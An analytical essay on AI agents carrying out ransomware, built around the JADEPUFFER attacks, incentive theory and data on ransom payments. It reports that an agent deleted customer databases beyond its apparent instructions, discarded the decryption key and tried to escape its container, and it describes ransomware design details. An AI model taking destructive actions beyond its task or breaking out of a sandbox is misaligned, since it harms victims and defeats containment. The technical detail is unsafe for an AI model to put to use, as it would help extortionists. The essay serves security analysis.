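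The table compares the remaining tasks with the instruction "encrypt and leave a note", and with the first JADEPUFFER attack as Clark reported it.

| Task | What the instruction specifies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | Nothing | The agent printed the key once and took no step to save it |
| Leave the victim able to pay | Nothing | Unknown, but the agent deleted customer databases |
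| Provide a working payment route | At most, that the note should name one | The note gave a Bitcoin address that may belong to a stranger |
| Match payments to victims | Nothing | The note gave no victim number |
| Answer messages | At most, that the note should give a contact | The note gave an email address |
| Decrypt | Nothing | Impossible if the key is gone |
| Avoid needless damage | Nothing | The agent deleted whole databases after leaving the note |

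Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports, citing Sysdig, that AI agents also negotiated with the victim, but Clark's report describes no negotiation. The email address appeared again in the second attack, so the operator probably controls it and gave it to the agent. If so, the operator had at least thought about hearing from victims, and the instructions went a little beyond encryption.

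Some of these tasks come days after the intrusion. The ransom note in the second attack promised a key within 48 hours of contact and threatened to delete it after seven days, so someone had to store keys and read email for at least a week. But people typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out. A key stored only in the agent's working session may be lost when the session ends.

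Leaving the victim able to pay also takes some thought. An extortionist who disables a company's email or billing records makes it harder for the company to negotiate or raise the money.

Needless damage is harder to define, because some damage is useful to an extortionist. The ransomware from the second attack contains Windows functions that delete the system's own recovery copies, which would help an extortionist by removing an alternative to paying. Deleting a customer database without copying it doesn't help, because the extortionist then has nothing to sell back. In the first attack, the agent described its targets in a code comment as "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI means return on investment), and it added one more because it was the largest. If the agent had copied the databases first, as it claimed in the comment, the operator could have sold them back, but without copies, choosing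 the most valuable databases only made the loss worse.

These deletions are a problem for the argument. An agent that literally followed "encrypt and leave a note" would have stopped after the note. Either the operator also asked for deletion, or the agent did more than its instructions required, which neglect of unstated tasks does not explain.

### Why instructions leave things out

Economists study delegation as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) and cannot see everything the agent does. In the usual account, trouble comes from conflicting interests, as when an employee would rather rest than work.

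A literal agent can cause the same trouble without having interests of its own. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the theory to AI and lists other sources of agency loss, which is roughly what a principal loses by relying on an agent. They include a badly specified task, missing context and a mistake in translating the principal's wishes into instructions. An operator whose agent discards the key has suffered this kind of loss.

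No instruction can cover every circumstance. The standard solution in economics is an incomplete contract, which sets a criterion for success and leaves the method open. This works if the criterion matches what the principal wants. An operator can check within minutes that every record is encrypted and the ransom note is in place, but can't fully check that paying victims will get their data back until one of them pays. Operators are therefore tempted to define success as encrypting the records and leaving the note, which an agent can fully satisfy while destroying the data.

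Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them, incentives direct the worker's attention as well as encouraging effort. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

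The effect follows from simple algebra. Let *t*<sub>1</sub> be the attention a worker gives to a measured task and *t*<sub>2</sub> the attention given to an unmeasured one. The worker earns *a*<sub>1</sub> for each unit of the first and *a*<sub>2</sub> for each unit of the second, and the personal cost *C* depends only on the total. The worker chooses *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> to maximize

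*a*<sub>1</sub> × *t*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> × *t*<sub>2</sub> − *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour for encrypting files and nothing for making them recoverable. An hour spent on recoverability instead of encryption loses the worker $30 and saves no effort, so the worker spends no time on it. Raising the rate for encryption leads to more encryption without making more files recoverable. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, which gives the worker no reason to favor the measured task.

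They also consider a worker who uses a valuable machine. A worker paid by output may run the machine too hard, because someone else bears the cost of the wear. A worker who owns the returns from the machine looks after it, sometimes too cautiously. In ransomware, the seized data is like the machine, since it earns money only while someone can still restore it. Under ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply the software and affiliates carry out the attacks. A human affiliate owns part of the return because they take a share of the ransom, while an AI agent owns none of it.

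The theory fits AI agents imperfectly. Workers in the theory neglect unmeasured tasks because attending to them takes effort, but JADEPUFFER's agent could have saved the key with a line or two of code. It did more work than that to correct the number of records in the ransom note, so the effort required can't explain the missing key. The theory applies more plausibly to training. If developers reward an AI model for results they can check, it may learn to produce those results and little else.

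Agents open extortion to inexperienced operators, who can leave larger gaps in the instructions they give. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could run the same kind of operation. An experienced criminal could ask for key wrapping, but such a person may not know that keys need special handling and so would not mention it.

An agent that writes its own code also makes these choices again in each attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model planned an attack and wrote the code for it. The code worked in most runs, but no two versions were identical, even with the same instructions on the same machine. The versions also differed in how they processed the encryption key.

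### When a stubborn agent helps the operator

An operator can also gain from an agent whose aims differ from their own, if the agent will carry out threats that the operator would be tempted to abandon. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose an operator holds the key to a victim's data and demands $300,000, and the victim offers $50,000. The operator will be tempted to accept, and a victim who expects this has no reason to offer more. Now suppose the operator hands the negotiation to an agent that accepts only the full amount and that nobody can overrule. The victim must pay $300,000 or lose the data. A victim who values the data at $1 million and trusts the promise of release should pay, and the operator then collects $250,000 more than if it had been able to compromise.

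This works only if the victim knows about the agent and believes the operator cannot intervene. If the victim doesn't know, it will keep making low offers, and the agent will keep refusing them.

A literal agent might make the threat more credible, since it would delete the decryption key at the deadline without considering whether waiting another day might bring payment. But its refusal to compromise on price doesn't assure the victim that it will release the key after payment, and it can't do so if it has already discarded the key.

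In principle, an operator could instead appoint an agent that always releases data on payment, but current models do not look dependable enough. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents on negotiating and carrying out contracts whose terms depended on later events. The agents left useful contingencies out of the contracts and broke them when that was convenient. They were not running extortion schemes, and breaking a deal out of self-interest differs from following an instruction too literally, but a victim who had paid would lose the data in either case.

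### One incident with two attackers

A hypothetical company keeps a trained AI model on a single server. Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical fine-tuned model for business use costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and labor and takes weeks or months. Rebuilding this company's model would cost $400,000 and take 40 days, and each day without it would cost the company $5,000. An attacker encrypts the model and demands $100,000.

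In one version, a human attacker keeps the key, and negotiation and decryption take five days. In the other, a literal agent encrypts the same files and leaves the same note but discards the key. The company spends five days negotiating and paying before it discovers that nobody can decrypt the model and starts to rebuild.

If the company has a backup, it can restore the server in two days. But the backup contains an older version of the model, so the company also spends $30,000 redoing the later work while it uses that version.

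| What the company does | Attacker | Data lost | Ransom paid | Downtime | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Person | None | $100,000 | 5 days | $125,000 |
| Pays | Literal agent | The whole model | $100,000 | 45 days | $725,000 |
| Refuses, with no backup | Either | The whole model | $0 | 40 days | $600,000 |
| Restores from a backup | Either | Work since the backup | $0 | 2 days | $40,000 |

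If a company pays, the agent's failure adds $600,000 to its costs, exactly the loss the ransom was supposed to prevent. The company also ends up $125,000 worse off than if it had refused, because it has lost the ransom and five days. The operator collects $100,000 in both versions.

A company that has a backup or would never pay loses the same amount to either attacker. The average extra loss from a missing key is therefore $600,000 multiplied by the chance that a victim pays. This loss shrinks as companies become better prepared and fewer of them pay, from $180,000 per attack if 30 percent pay to $60,000 if 10 percent do.

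Victims who refuse to pay have a small chance of recovering their files later if they keep the encrypted copies and someone finds the key or a flaw in the software. ZeroFox gives the example of FunkSec, a group whose careless handling of keys allowed the security company Avast to release a free decryptor. Victims lose that chance if an agent generates a strong random key and every copy of the key is lost.

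The comparison also assumes that the agent only encrypts the model and leaves a note. An agent that also deleted other databases, as JADEPUFFER's did, would harm victims whether or not they paid, and only a backup it couldn't reach would help them.

### Whether a longer instruction would solve the problem

An operator could instead write "encrypt, keep the key and decrypt on payment". An agent that followed this as literally as "encrypt and leave a note" would return the data to victims who paid. The argument that literal agents destroy more therefore depends on operators giving poor instructions, and operators can learn to write better ones.

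The longer instruction still leaves gaps. "Keep the key" does not specify where, and an agent might store it in a database that it later deletes. "On payment" does not settle how to handle a partial payment, a late one, or one with no sign of who sent it. If the agent does nothing in a doubtful case, the data stays locked.

Small failure rates also compound across tasks. Suppose recovery depends on five tasks: keeping the key, providing a payment route, matching the payment, answering the victim and decrypting. If each independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, a victim who pays recovers the data about 77 percent of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). At 99 percent per task, the figure rises to 95 percent. The same calculation applies to human attackers, so agents would destroy more data this way only if they were less reliable at these tasks than people are.

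The operator could also give the agent a purpose instead of steps. But an agent told only to "get paid" might take the money and stop without releasing the data, since releasing it earns nothing more from this victim. The purpose would have to include the operator's interest in getting paid by future victims.

A more dependable solution is to keep the key from the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing work so that one person handles the tasks that are easy to measure and another handles the rest. They also show that restrictions can substitute for incentives when performance is hard to judge. An operator can apply both ideas by giving the agent finished ransomware to run.

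In JADEPUFFER's second attack, the ransomware, which Clark calls ENCFORGE, had key wrapping built in. Its note asked victims to quote a unique ID, which would help match each payment to the right key. The program could also restart after an interruption without encrypting the same files twice, which would have corrupted them. The agent's job was to get the program out of a container (an isolated environment for running software) and onto the host machine. It wrote and revised its scripts for this in about five and a half minutes.

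The final script ran a trial scan, started the encryption and then counted the files ending in ".locked". That count measures how much data the program encrypted, but the script did not test whether anyone could decrypt it. The software now handled the key, so the agent could be as literal as before.

Ready-made ransomware can have faults of its own that it repeats with every victim. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) found that VECT 2.0 permanently destroys any file larger than 128 kilobytes. For each of these files, the software discards three of the four nonces, numbers needed for decryption, so the extortionists cannot restore the file even if they have the key. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports a similar failure in Sicarii, a ransomware-as-a-service operation that began advertising for affiliates in December 2025. A coding error in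 its key handling, which AI coding tools may have introduced, leaves victims unable to recover their data even if they pay. An affiliate who used either program and intended to honor a payment could still destroy as much data as an agent that had thrown away the key.

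## The case that the profit motive will repair the fault

Victims have less reason to pay once they hear that an attacker's software ruins files for good. On this view, an operator who cannot collect ransoms will fix the tool, copy one that works or give up extortion, and the damage from extortion by agents will drift back toward the human baseline. This can happen even if the agent never understands what its operator wants.

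The argument assumes that the fault costs the operator money and that the operator notices. A victim who asks to see one file decrypted before paying would expose a missing key at once. If victims pay first and complain afterwards, only the prospect of future ransoms gives the operator a reason to fix the fault.

### What makes criminals change their methods

In a commentary for RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl make a general version of this case, arguing that ransomware criminals change their methods only when doing so raises profits or restores profits that better defenses have reduced. The ransomware boom of the late 2010s relied on many techniques that banking malware had used for nearly a decade. The criminals had changed their business, though, by targeting organizations that could afford larger ransoms instead of individuals, and by starting to specialize in different parts of the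 work.

Lyne and MacColl also doubt that breaking in is what limits criminals' income. When the Cl0p group exploited a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit, it took data from more than a thousand victims at once and then seemed to struggle to manage them all. An agent that breaks in faster would not have helped. They therefore expect criminals to keep experimenting with autonomous agents, but to adopt them widely only if existing methods become much less profitable.

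A tool that cannot return data is of little use to an extortion business. But the same account gives reason to doubt that criminals will repair one quickly. Lyne and MacColl describe most groups as followers that do the minimum that works, more like badly run startups than research labs. They would probably copy a working decryptor before debugging an agent, and might leave a fault alone while money was still coming in.

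Lyne and MacColl overstate one point when they write that a human oversees JADEPUFFER's attacks at every stage. Clark says people handled only the preparation, and he told the news site CyberScoop that the model did work that used to require a skilled human. Someone watching every stage of the first attack could have copied the key when the agent printed it.

ZeroFox expects the profit motive to affect newcomers and established groups differently. It forecasts with moderate confidence that inexperienced criminals will keep trying out fully autonomous attacks in public, with broken encryption and invented payment details. It expects established groups to develop agents privately and wait until they are reliable enough for negotiation and payment operations. Groups such as Qilin, Akira and LockBit earn their money through affiliates and negotiated ransoms, and both sources of income depend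 on victims believing that they will get a working decryptor if they pay.

If this is right, the known cases are a biased sample. Researchers see the failures of careless operators, who get caught, while competent operators have good reason to stay quiet. ZeroFox concludes that public cases understate how far agents have developed. The same bias would lead researchers to overestimate how often agents lose keys.

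The forecast about established groups is hard to test because their silence fits it whether they are building agents or ignoring them. ZeroFox acknowledges that a lack of chatter is not evidence that nothing is happening. As of August 2026, it had found no ready-made kit for autonomous attacks on sale. It traced reports that major ransomware brands had "confirmed AI agent integration" to marketing material.

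ZeroFox expects faster change than Lyne and MacColl do. It thinks agents will very likely reshape the work of ransomware affiliates within six to 12 months. It compares their spread to that of double extortion, which the Maze group pioneered in late 2019 and at least 15 ransomware families had adopted by the end of 2020. But double extortion spread quickly because it let criminals demand payment even from victims who had good backups. That weakens the comparison, because an agent that loses decryption keys gives criminals less to sell.

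### The second JADEPUFFER attack

The best evidence for a repair is the attack that Clark described on July 20, 2026. The operator's agent returned to the same Langflow server through the same flaw. It searched for credentials again and found that it could control Docker, the software that runs containers. It then tried to download a ransomware program, ENCFORGE, from the attacker's server, but the download failed, apparently because the agent requested "lockd" instead of ".lockd". The agent tried several times to break out of its container, then issued a live encryption command on the host machine.

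ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including saved AI models, training datasets and the indexes that AI applications use to search by meaning. An operator can add more, and the help text gives two AI model formats as examples, so Clark concludes that the developer designed it for companies that build or run AI systems. ENCFORGE closes any program that has a file open, then encrypts only selected regions of the file to save time. It deletes itself when it finishes.

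Clark's title describes ENCFORGE as "ransomware built to destroy AI models", but its design suits someone who hopes to sell the files back.

| | First attack | ENCFORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric key | The agent printed it once and took no step to save it | The program wraps it with a built-in public key |
| Private key | None existed | The operator can make one in advance with a companion tool, keyforge |
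| Payment | The note gave a Bitcoin address of doubtful ownership | The note tells victims to email for instructions |
| Identifying the victim | The note gave no victim number | The note asks for a unique ID |

ENCFORGE wraps its symmetric keys, so an operator who holds the private key can recover them. It encrypts files with AES in counter mode, which uses the symmetric key and a running counter to produce a stream of bytes and combines that stream with the data. Combining the encrypted data with the same stream restores the original.

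A decryptor therefore needs the private key, the wrapped symmetric key, the counter's starting value for each file and some record of which regions the program encrypted. ENCFORGE has no networking code, so everything except the private key has to stay on the victim's disk. If any of it goes missing, as in VECT's fault, files can be lost even though the operator holds the private key.

Clark's analysis shows that the program wraps its keys, but he does not report testing whether anyone could reverse the encryption. He knows of keyforge only from an error message with an instruction to run it. He says in one place that the program uses one key per run and in another that it uses one per file, which affects how many wrapped keys have to survive. The note includes a request for a unique ID, but the text he reproduces doesn't contain an ID.

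The operator has a strong reason to make recovery work, because it would have only the encrypted files to bargain with. ENCFORGE cannot copy data out of the victim's network, and Clark saw no sign that the agent had stolen any. A double-extortion group with a broken decryptor can still charge victims to keep their data private.

### Whether it was a repair

ZeroFox treats ENCFORGE as a fix for the earlier mistake, made in a three-week development cycle. But three weeks is roughly the time between Sysdig's two reports, which may differ from the time between the attacks. Kapko (2026), in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, dates the first attack to late June. Clark places the second after he published his first report in early July, and his detection rule for ENCFORGE is dated July 15. The attacks could have been anywhere from a few days to a little over three weeks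 apart.

ZeroFox acknowledges that the operator may have had ENCFORGE before the first attack. If so, the operator repaired nothing and had just not used the better tool. A practical reason would be that ENCFORGE encrypts files on a machine the attacker controls, whereas in the first attack the agent had only a login to the production database. Clark's first report describes the agent looking for a way from the database into the underlying system, but no successful escape. The agent instead encrypted the records with the database's own function.

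This also limits what ENCFORGE can fix. If the operator attacks another database with only a login, the agent will have to improvise its encryption again and could lose the key again.

If the operator did build ENCFORGE in response to the failure, it must have found out about the missing key somehow, and Clark reports no payment that would have revealed it. The operator could have read about the fault in Sysdig's first report. But that report also showed that Sysdig had recorded everything the agent did on the Langflow server, timed to the second, so an operator with its own logs could have worked out which server Sysdig was watching. Going back there with new ransomware was a strange choice for someone who had studied the report. It makes more sense if the operator had not read it closely, or if its agents return to old targets automatically.

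The server was almost certainly a decoy. Sysdig had planted text on it to find out whether an intruder could read. Clark wrote that one stolen file ended up "inside the jail" and that Sysdig logged it as a captured artifact, terms researchers use for a monitored trap. He also mentioned sessions weeks apart, so Sysdig must have left a vulnerable server running while intruders came and went. But he doesn't call it a decoy outright, and ZeroFox assumes the operator had returned to the original victim's environment.

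The first attack reached a real company, because the agent moved from the Langflow server to someone else's production database. In the second attack, according to Clark, the agent broke out of the container onto the Langflow server's host and encrypted from there. If that host belonged to Sysdig, nobody's AI models were at risk.

ENCFORGE may not have run. After the failed download, the agent looked for the program in a temporary folder and found nothing. Its final script appears to copy the program from that same folder, and Clark does not explain how the file could have got there. Sysdig has not published the script's count of ".locked" files. The Hacker News (2026) concluded that the evidence shows a live encryption attempt but not how many files, if any, the program encrypted.

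Clark took labels in the agent's commands as a sign that the operator was tracking this machine as part of a larger campaign, though Sysdig disclosed no other victims. By mid-July the operator had software that could in principle return a victim's data, but nobody has seen its decryptor work.

### How established criminals divide the work

Akira provides better evidence that profit can make criminals care about recovery. The group had collected at least $245 million in ransoms by September 2025. CyberScoop's *Akira ransomware group can achieve initial access to data encryption* reports that the security company Halcyon found that Akira temporarily saves files under its own ".akira" extension during encryption. If something interrupts the process, these checkpoints allow the files to be recovered later. This matters most for large files such as server images, which an interruption could otherwise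 leave half encrypted with no reliable record of where the program stopped.

Halcyon attributes this care to money rather than ethics, since a business is more likely to pay if it expects the decryptor to work. But it also says that most ransomware operators spend only 5 to 10 percent of their development time on decryption and the rest on encryption. They all have the same incentive, yet most seem to put much less effort into decryption than Akira does.

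Experienced criminals can also use AI without trusting it with the keys. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes an attack in the UK that the security company Bitdefender investigated. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware operation broke into a school and linked its network to those of other schools to reach them too. Nine times, the attacker retried a failed command after 40 to 101 seconds, regardless of how much of the command had changed, but moving on to a new task took minutes.

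Baciu thinks this looks like a person choosing each step and a language model handling the retries. A complete rewrite of one command arrived 47 seconds after the previous attempt, about as fast as an earlier change to a single call. A person writing it by hand would probably have needed longer. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so it cannot rule out that someone was copying commands and error messages to and from a chatbot.

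The affiliate brought the encryptor as finished software, separate from the rest of the attack, which mostly used tools built into Windows and a few public hacking tools. On Baciu's reading, the model did the repetitive work of getting from one network to the next, where error messages show whether an attempt has succeeded. The model would get no such message if a key went missing.

The case only partly fits ZeroFox's forecast that the next publicly attributed agentic campaign would come from an unknown or little-known group rather than one of the ten largest. 3AM is an existing brand with affiliates, but it isn't one of the four groups (Qilin, The Gentlemen, Akira and DragonForce) that GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware Insights from Q2 2026* names as responsible for a disproportionate share of attacks.

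Other criminals use models before or after the intrusion. ZeroFox cites a system that the security company Sophos disclosed in June 2026. Its AI agents developed and tested ransomware that could evade security software, while people deployed the ransomware and handled the negotiations. GuidePoint finds criminals using AI for reconnaissance, analysis of stolen data and ransom negotiations, but not for new methods of attack.

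FulcrumSec is the main example of AI in negotiation. According to Lawfare, the group began operating around September 2025 and claims to have breached 25 organizations, using simple methods such as exposed passwords and unpatched software. It has a language model search the stolen data for material that will put pressure on the victim, then uses the findings to negotiate firmly. Lyne and MacColl explain that this is valuable because ransomware groups often steal whole databases that they lack the time, knowledge or English to read, so the few sensitive documents go unnoticed.

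FulcrumSec mostly steals data rather than encrypting it, so it has no decryption key to lose. An operator whose agents keep ruining files could also switch to theft, and its victims would then keep their data. They would instead face the threat of disclosure, which paying does not reliably prevent. When Britain's National Crime Agency disrupted LockBit in 2024, it found that the group still held data stolen from victims who had paid.

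### Damage before repair

Even a quick repair comes too late for the victims whose cases reveal the fault. Their number depends on how fast the operator attacks compared with how fast it learns.

Suppose 30 percent of victims will pay, the agent loses every key, and the operator fixes the fault after the first complaint. If the operator attacks one company at a time and waits for each case to end, only one victim pays without getting its data back. If the operator encrypts the data of 400 companies in one night, about 120 will pay without getting their data back, because all the keys are lost before anyone can complain.

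Campaigns of that size are already possible. Arete, an incident-response company, describes an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents in late August 2026 to build and launch exploits for the print-management software PaperCut. The campaign compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organizations in 48 countries. It was unclear whether the attacker planned to deploy ransomware or pass the access to other criminals. If the access went to an established group, that group might encrypt the victims' files with its own encryptor.

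Operators also learn about some faults sooner than others. A weakness that lets victims recover files for free directly costs the operator ransoms. *Decrypting Encrypted files from Akira Ransomware* (2025) reports that the security company Avast found a bug in an early version of Akira's software and released a free decryptor, and that the group then changed its encryption. The new version, in use since late 2023, also had a weakness, and the article's author published a way to exploit it in March 2025. So even a well-run group can go more than a year without fixing a fault.

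A fault that destroys data can be harder to notice because the ransom still arrives. Human developers also make this mistake. The software company Admin By Request reports that ransomware from the Nitrogen group overwrote part of its own public key during encryption, which prevented decryption. An operator with an agent could catch most such errors with little effort by telling it to encrypt and restore a test file before the attack, but operators who don't know they need this test are the most likely to skip it.

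There may be many newcomers. GuidePoint Security tracked 124 ransomware groups in 2025, 46 percent more than the year before. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official now at Halcyon, predicted that AI would help novices much more than sophisticated criminals in the near future (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). ZeroFox likewise expects agents to add new operators rather than replace existing ones. If each newcomer has to learn about keys by failing, the damage will continue even though every operator eventually improves.

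Suppose 40 newcomers a year all start with an agent that loses keys. If each attacks one company at a time and learns from the first complaint, 40 paying victims lose their data. If each begins by attacking 400 companies at once, 4,800 paying victims do. GuidePoint counted 7,515 publicly posted ransomware victims in 2025, so 40 more would add little to existing harm, while 4,800 more would add a great deal. Both estimates are too high if some newcomers rent working ransomware or read about the mistake in time to avoid it, which seems likely.

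Finally, operators who fail might leave the trade. This works best when attacks are expensive, but Clark points out that an attacker who runs agents on stolen AI accounts pays almost nothing. If an attack costs $10 and the ransom is $10,000, an operator breaks even when one victim in 1,000 pays, whether or not that victim gets anything back.

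## The case that broken bargaining weakens extortion

Ransomware is profitable because extortionists have a reputation for returning data, and victims pay only if they expect to get theirs back. If agents keep losing decryption keys and victims find out, victims should stop paying, extortionists should earn less, and some should give up. On this view, an attack that leaves one victim's data unrecoverable also helps protect other companies.

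Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) supports the first half of this argument, that victims are less likely to pay when they doubt what will happen afterward. Coveware, which advises extortion victims and belongs to the software company Veeam, attributes the record-low share of its clients who paid in the second quarter of 2026 largely to such doubts. It does not claim that attacks will fall as a result, and that half of the argument is harder to defend.

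### Extortionists and the market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how bad goods can drive out good ones. His example was the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are defective ("lemons") and buyers do not. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) restates his argument that buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will pay only an average price. If a good car is worth more than that to its seller, the seller leaves the market. The remaining cars are worse, so buyers offer even less, and eventually only lemons may be for sale.

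*You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) argues that in markets where criminals buy from one another, honest sellers cannot match the prices of people selling worthless goods. When the honest sellers leave, buyers conclude that everything on offer is bad.

A ransomware victim also buys something it cannot fully inspect. Suppose a victim has no backup, values its data at $1 million, and cannot tell reliable extortionists, who always restore the data, from unreliable ones, who never do. If 60 percent are reliable, the victim should pay at most $600,000. Suppose also that a reliable extortionist needs $300,000 from each paying victim to cover its costs, including attacks on victims who refuse to pay, while an unreliable one needs $1,000. Both kinds would then profit from a $600,000 ransom.

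If novices then enter with agents that lose keys, the share of extortionists who are reliable falls to 25 percent. The victim should now pay no more than $250,000, so the reliable extortionists lose money and leave. A victim who knew that only unreliable extortionists remained would pay nothing.

Unlike car buyers, victims would be better off if this market collapsed. But the extortionists who return data would leave first, so a growing share of attacks would end in permanent data loss during the collapse. Those who never return data could also continue as long as some victims paid out of ignorance or desperation.

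Reliable extortionists can slow the collapse by showing victims that they are reliable. They can decrypt a sample file, and Ryan and colleagues note that some offer "customer service", guiding victims through decryption. Negotiators also keep records of how known groups behave, but these are becoming less useful as the trade fragments. No group accounted for more than 6 percent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, and Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) calls focusing on particular groups' names a losing strategy.

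### What payment rates show about trust

Four organizations publish figures on how many victims pay. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) covers Coveware's clients and warns that they are not a representative sample. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates a rate for ransomware victims generally, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists Chainalysis's figures since 2022. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) covers 29 negotiations that GuidePoint handled, in which about six clients paid. Sophos (2026) uses a survey to estimate the rate for victims whose data the attackers encrypted.

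| Source | Earlier share that paid | Latest share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Veeam, for Coveware's clients | 77% in 2019, 30% in 2024 | 24% in 2025, 19% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Chainalysis | More than 60% in 2024 | 28% in 2025 |
| GuidePoint | 50% in the third quarter of 2025 | Just under 21% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | About 50% on average over four years | 48% in the 2026 survey |

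Coveware's rate rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, which it regards as ordinary variation near a historic low.

Under the payment rule, better backups reduce what victims will pay, just as distrust does, so a falling payment rate alone does not show that trust has fallen.

Payment rates in cases of pure data theft come closer to isolating the effect of trust, because backups can't stop attackers from publishing the data. In the second quarter of 2026, 15 percent of Coveware's clients in such cases paid, a record low. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid when the Cl0p group stole data through Accellion's file-transfer software in 2021.

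Victims have had good reasons to doubt extortionists' promises. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market-intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid for its deletion, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names. Later that year, the Silent Ransom Group's chat logs leaked, exposing several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret. Victims also have a legal reason to refuse, because, as Coveware points out, paying rarely frees a company from its duty to report a breach.

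The evidence so far concerns the promise to delete stolen data. An agent that loses keys breaks the promise to decrypt, and there is much weaker evidence that victims have stopped believing that promise. The Sophos survey, which counts only victims with encrypted data, shows hardly any change in the payment rate. Coveware's overall rate may have fallen partly because its mix of cases changed. According to Veeam, the share involving encryption or other disruption dropped from 58 to 42 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026.

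Victims' doubts that attackers will delete stolen data could lead to more encryption. Coveware expects that some groups may return to simpler tactics with more predictable results. That probably means encrypting data, since a victim can check whether a decryptor works.

Total ransomware payments have barely changed. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* puts them at $820 million in 2025, about 8 percent less than in 2024. That decline may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It first counted $813 million for 2024, later raised this to $892 million, and expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware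 Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

Attacks do not seem to have fallen either. Chainalysis found that the number of attacks criminals claimed rose by 50 percent in 2025. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record.

These lists are a poor measure of attacks, though, because groups mainly use them to expose victims who have not paid. Suppose groups list everyone who refuses and nobody who pays. At Coveware's annual payment rates, the fall in payments between 2024 and 2025 would lengthen the lists by 9 percent even if the number of attacks stayed the same. At Chainalysis' rates, the lists would nearly double. The number of attacks may therefore have risen much less than 50 percent, or not at all, but these figures are no evidence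 that refusing to pay has driven extortionists out of business.

### The operation against LockBit

In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and other police forces attacked the reputation of LockBit, a ransomware-as-a-service group, by taking over its platform in Operation Cronos. According to an NCA statement reproduced in *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024), police obtained 2,500 decryption keys, every affiliate's username, and the record of LockBit's negotiations with victims.

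The police used this material to undermine LockBit with its victims. They offered victims decryption keys, so some no longer needed to buy them, and revealed that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete. According to Analyst1's *LockBit Takedown & Operation Cronos*, the press had usually publicized LockBit's latest victims, but in the following week it focused on the group's defeat and broken promise.

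They also turned affiliates against the group. *Operation Cronos*, a secondhand account on besthub.dev, says the police published the usernames of 194 affiliates and only 69 returned to the platform. LockBit's administrator, LockBitSupp, could do little to reassure them. Two Russian-language forums had banned him two weeks earlier, and Trend Micro thinks LockBit could have responded better if he had still had access.

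LockBit relaunched but never fully recovered. Pogorelec reports that it listed fewer victims each quarter of 2026 and dropped out of the ten most active groups. Affiliates who had moved to rivals may have decided not to return.

The police had also seized LockBit's systems and identified the people who used them, so the loss of trust cannot account for the whole decline. LockBit's decline also did not obviously hurt ransomware as a whole, since affiliates could join other groups.

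LockBit also kept a good reputation for a long time without deserving it. According to Coveware, many professionals had advised victims to pay because LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. Nobody could check whether it did until police infiltrated the group. A victim whose decryptor fails finds out almost immediately, so an agent that loses keys should ruin its operator's reputation much faster, provided the operator keeps using the same name.

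### New names and attackers without one

An extortionist with a bad reputation can choose a new name. Of the 117 ransomware brands that listed victims in the third quarter of 2026, 42 were doing so for the first time. Some presumably belonged to experienced criminals starting again, though Pogorelec does not say how many. One new brand, Orova, appeared in July and listed 35 victims in August but only two in September.

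An extortion group that changes its name loses whatever its old reputation was worth. Suppose that victims will pay $500,000 to a group with a good record and $200,000 to an unknown one. An established group that cheats a victim and changes its name loses $300,000 on every later ransom until it earns trust again. A newcomer that cheats can still collect $200,000 under its next name, so concern for its reputation gives it no reason to deal honestly.

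Victims can respond by trusting all unknown groups less. That hurts newcomers who cheat, but also newcomers who would have returned the data, as in Akerlof's market for lemons. Established groups might even gain, because a proven record becomes more valuable when most alternatives are unreliable.

Attackers who go by the name of the ransomware they use cause further confusion, since a victim may know the software's record but not the attacker's. In January 2020, Coveware handled a case involving Dharma, a type of ransomware with a fairly reliable record. The attackers vanished for several weeks, then said a virus had sickened their whole team and they could not deliver anything. Coveware thought this was an excuse until the COVID-19 pandemic spread a few months later.

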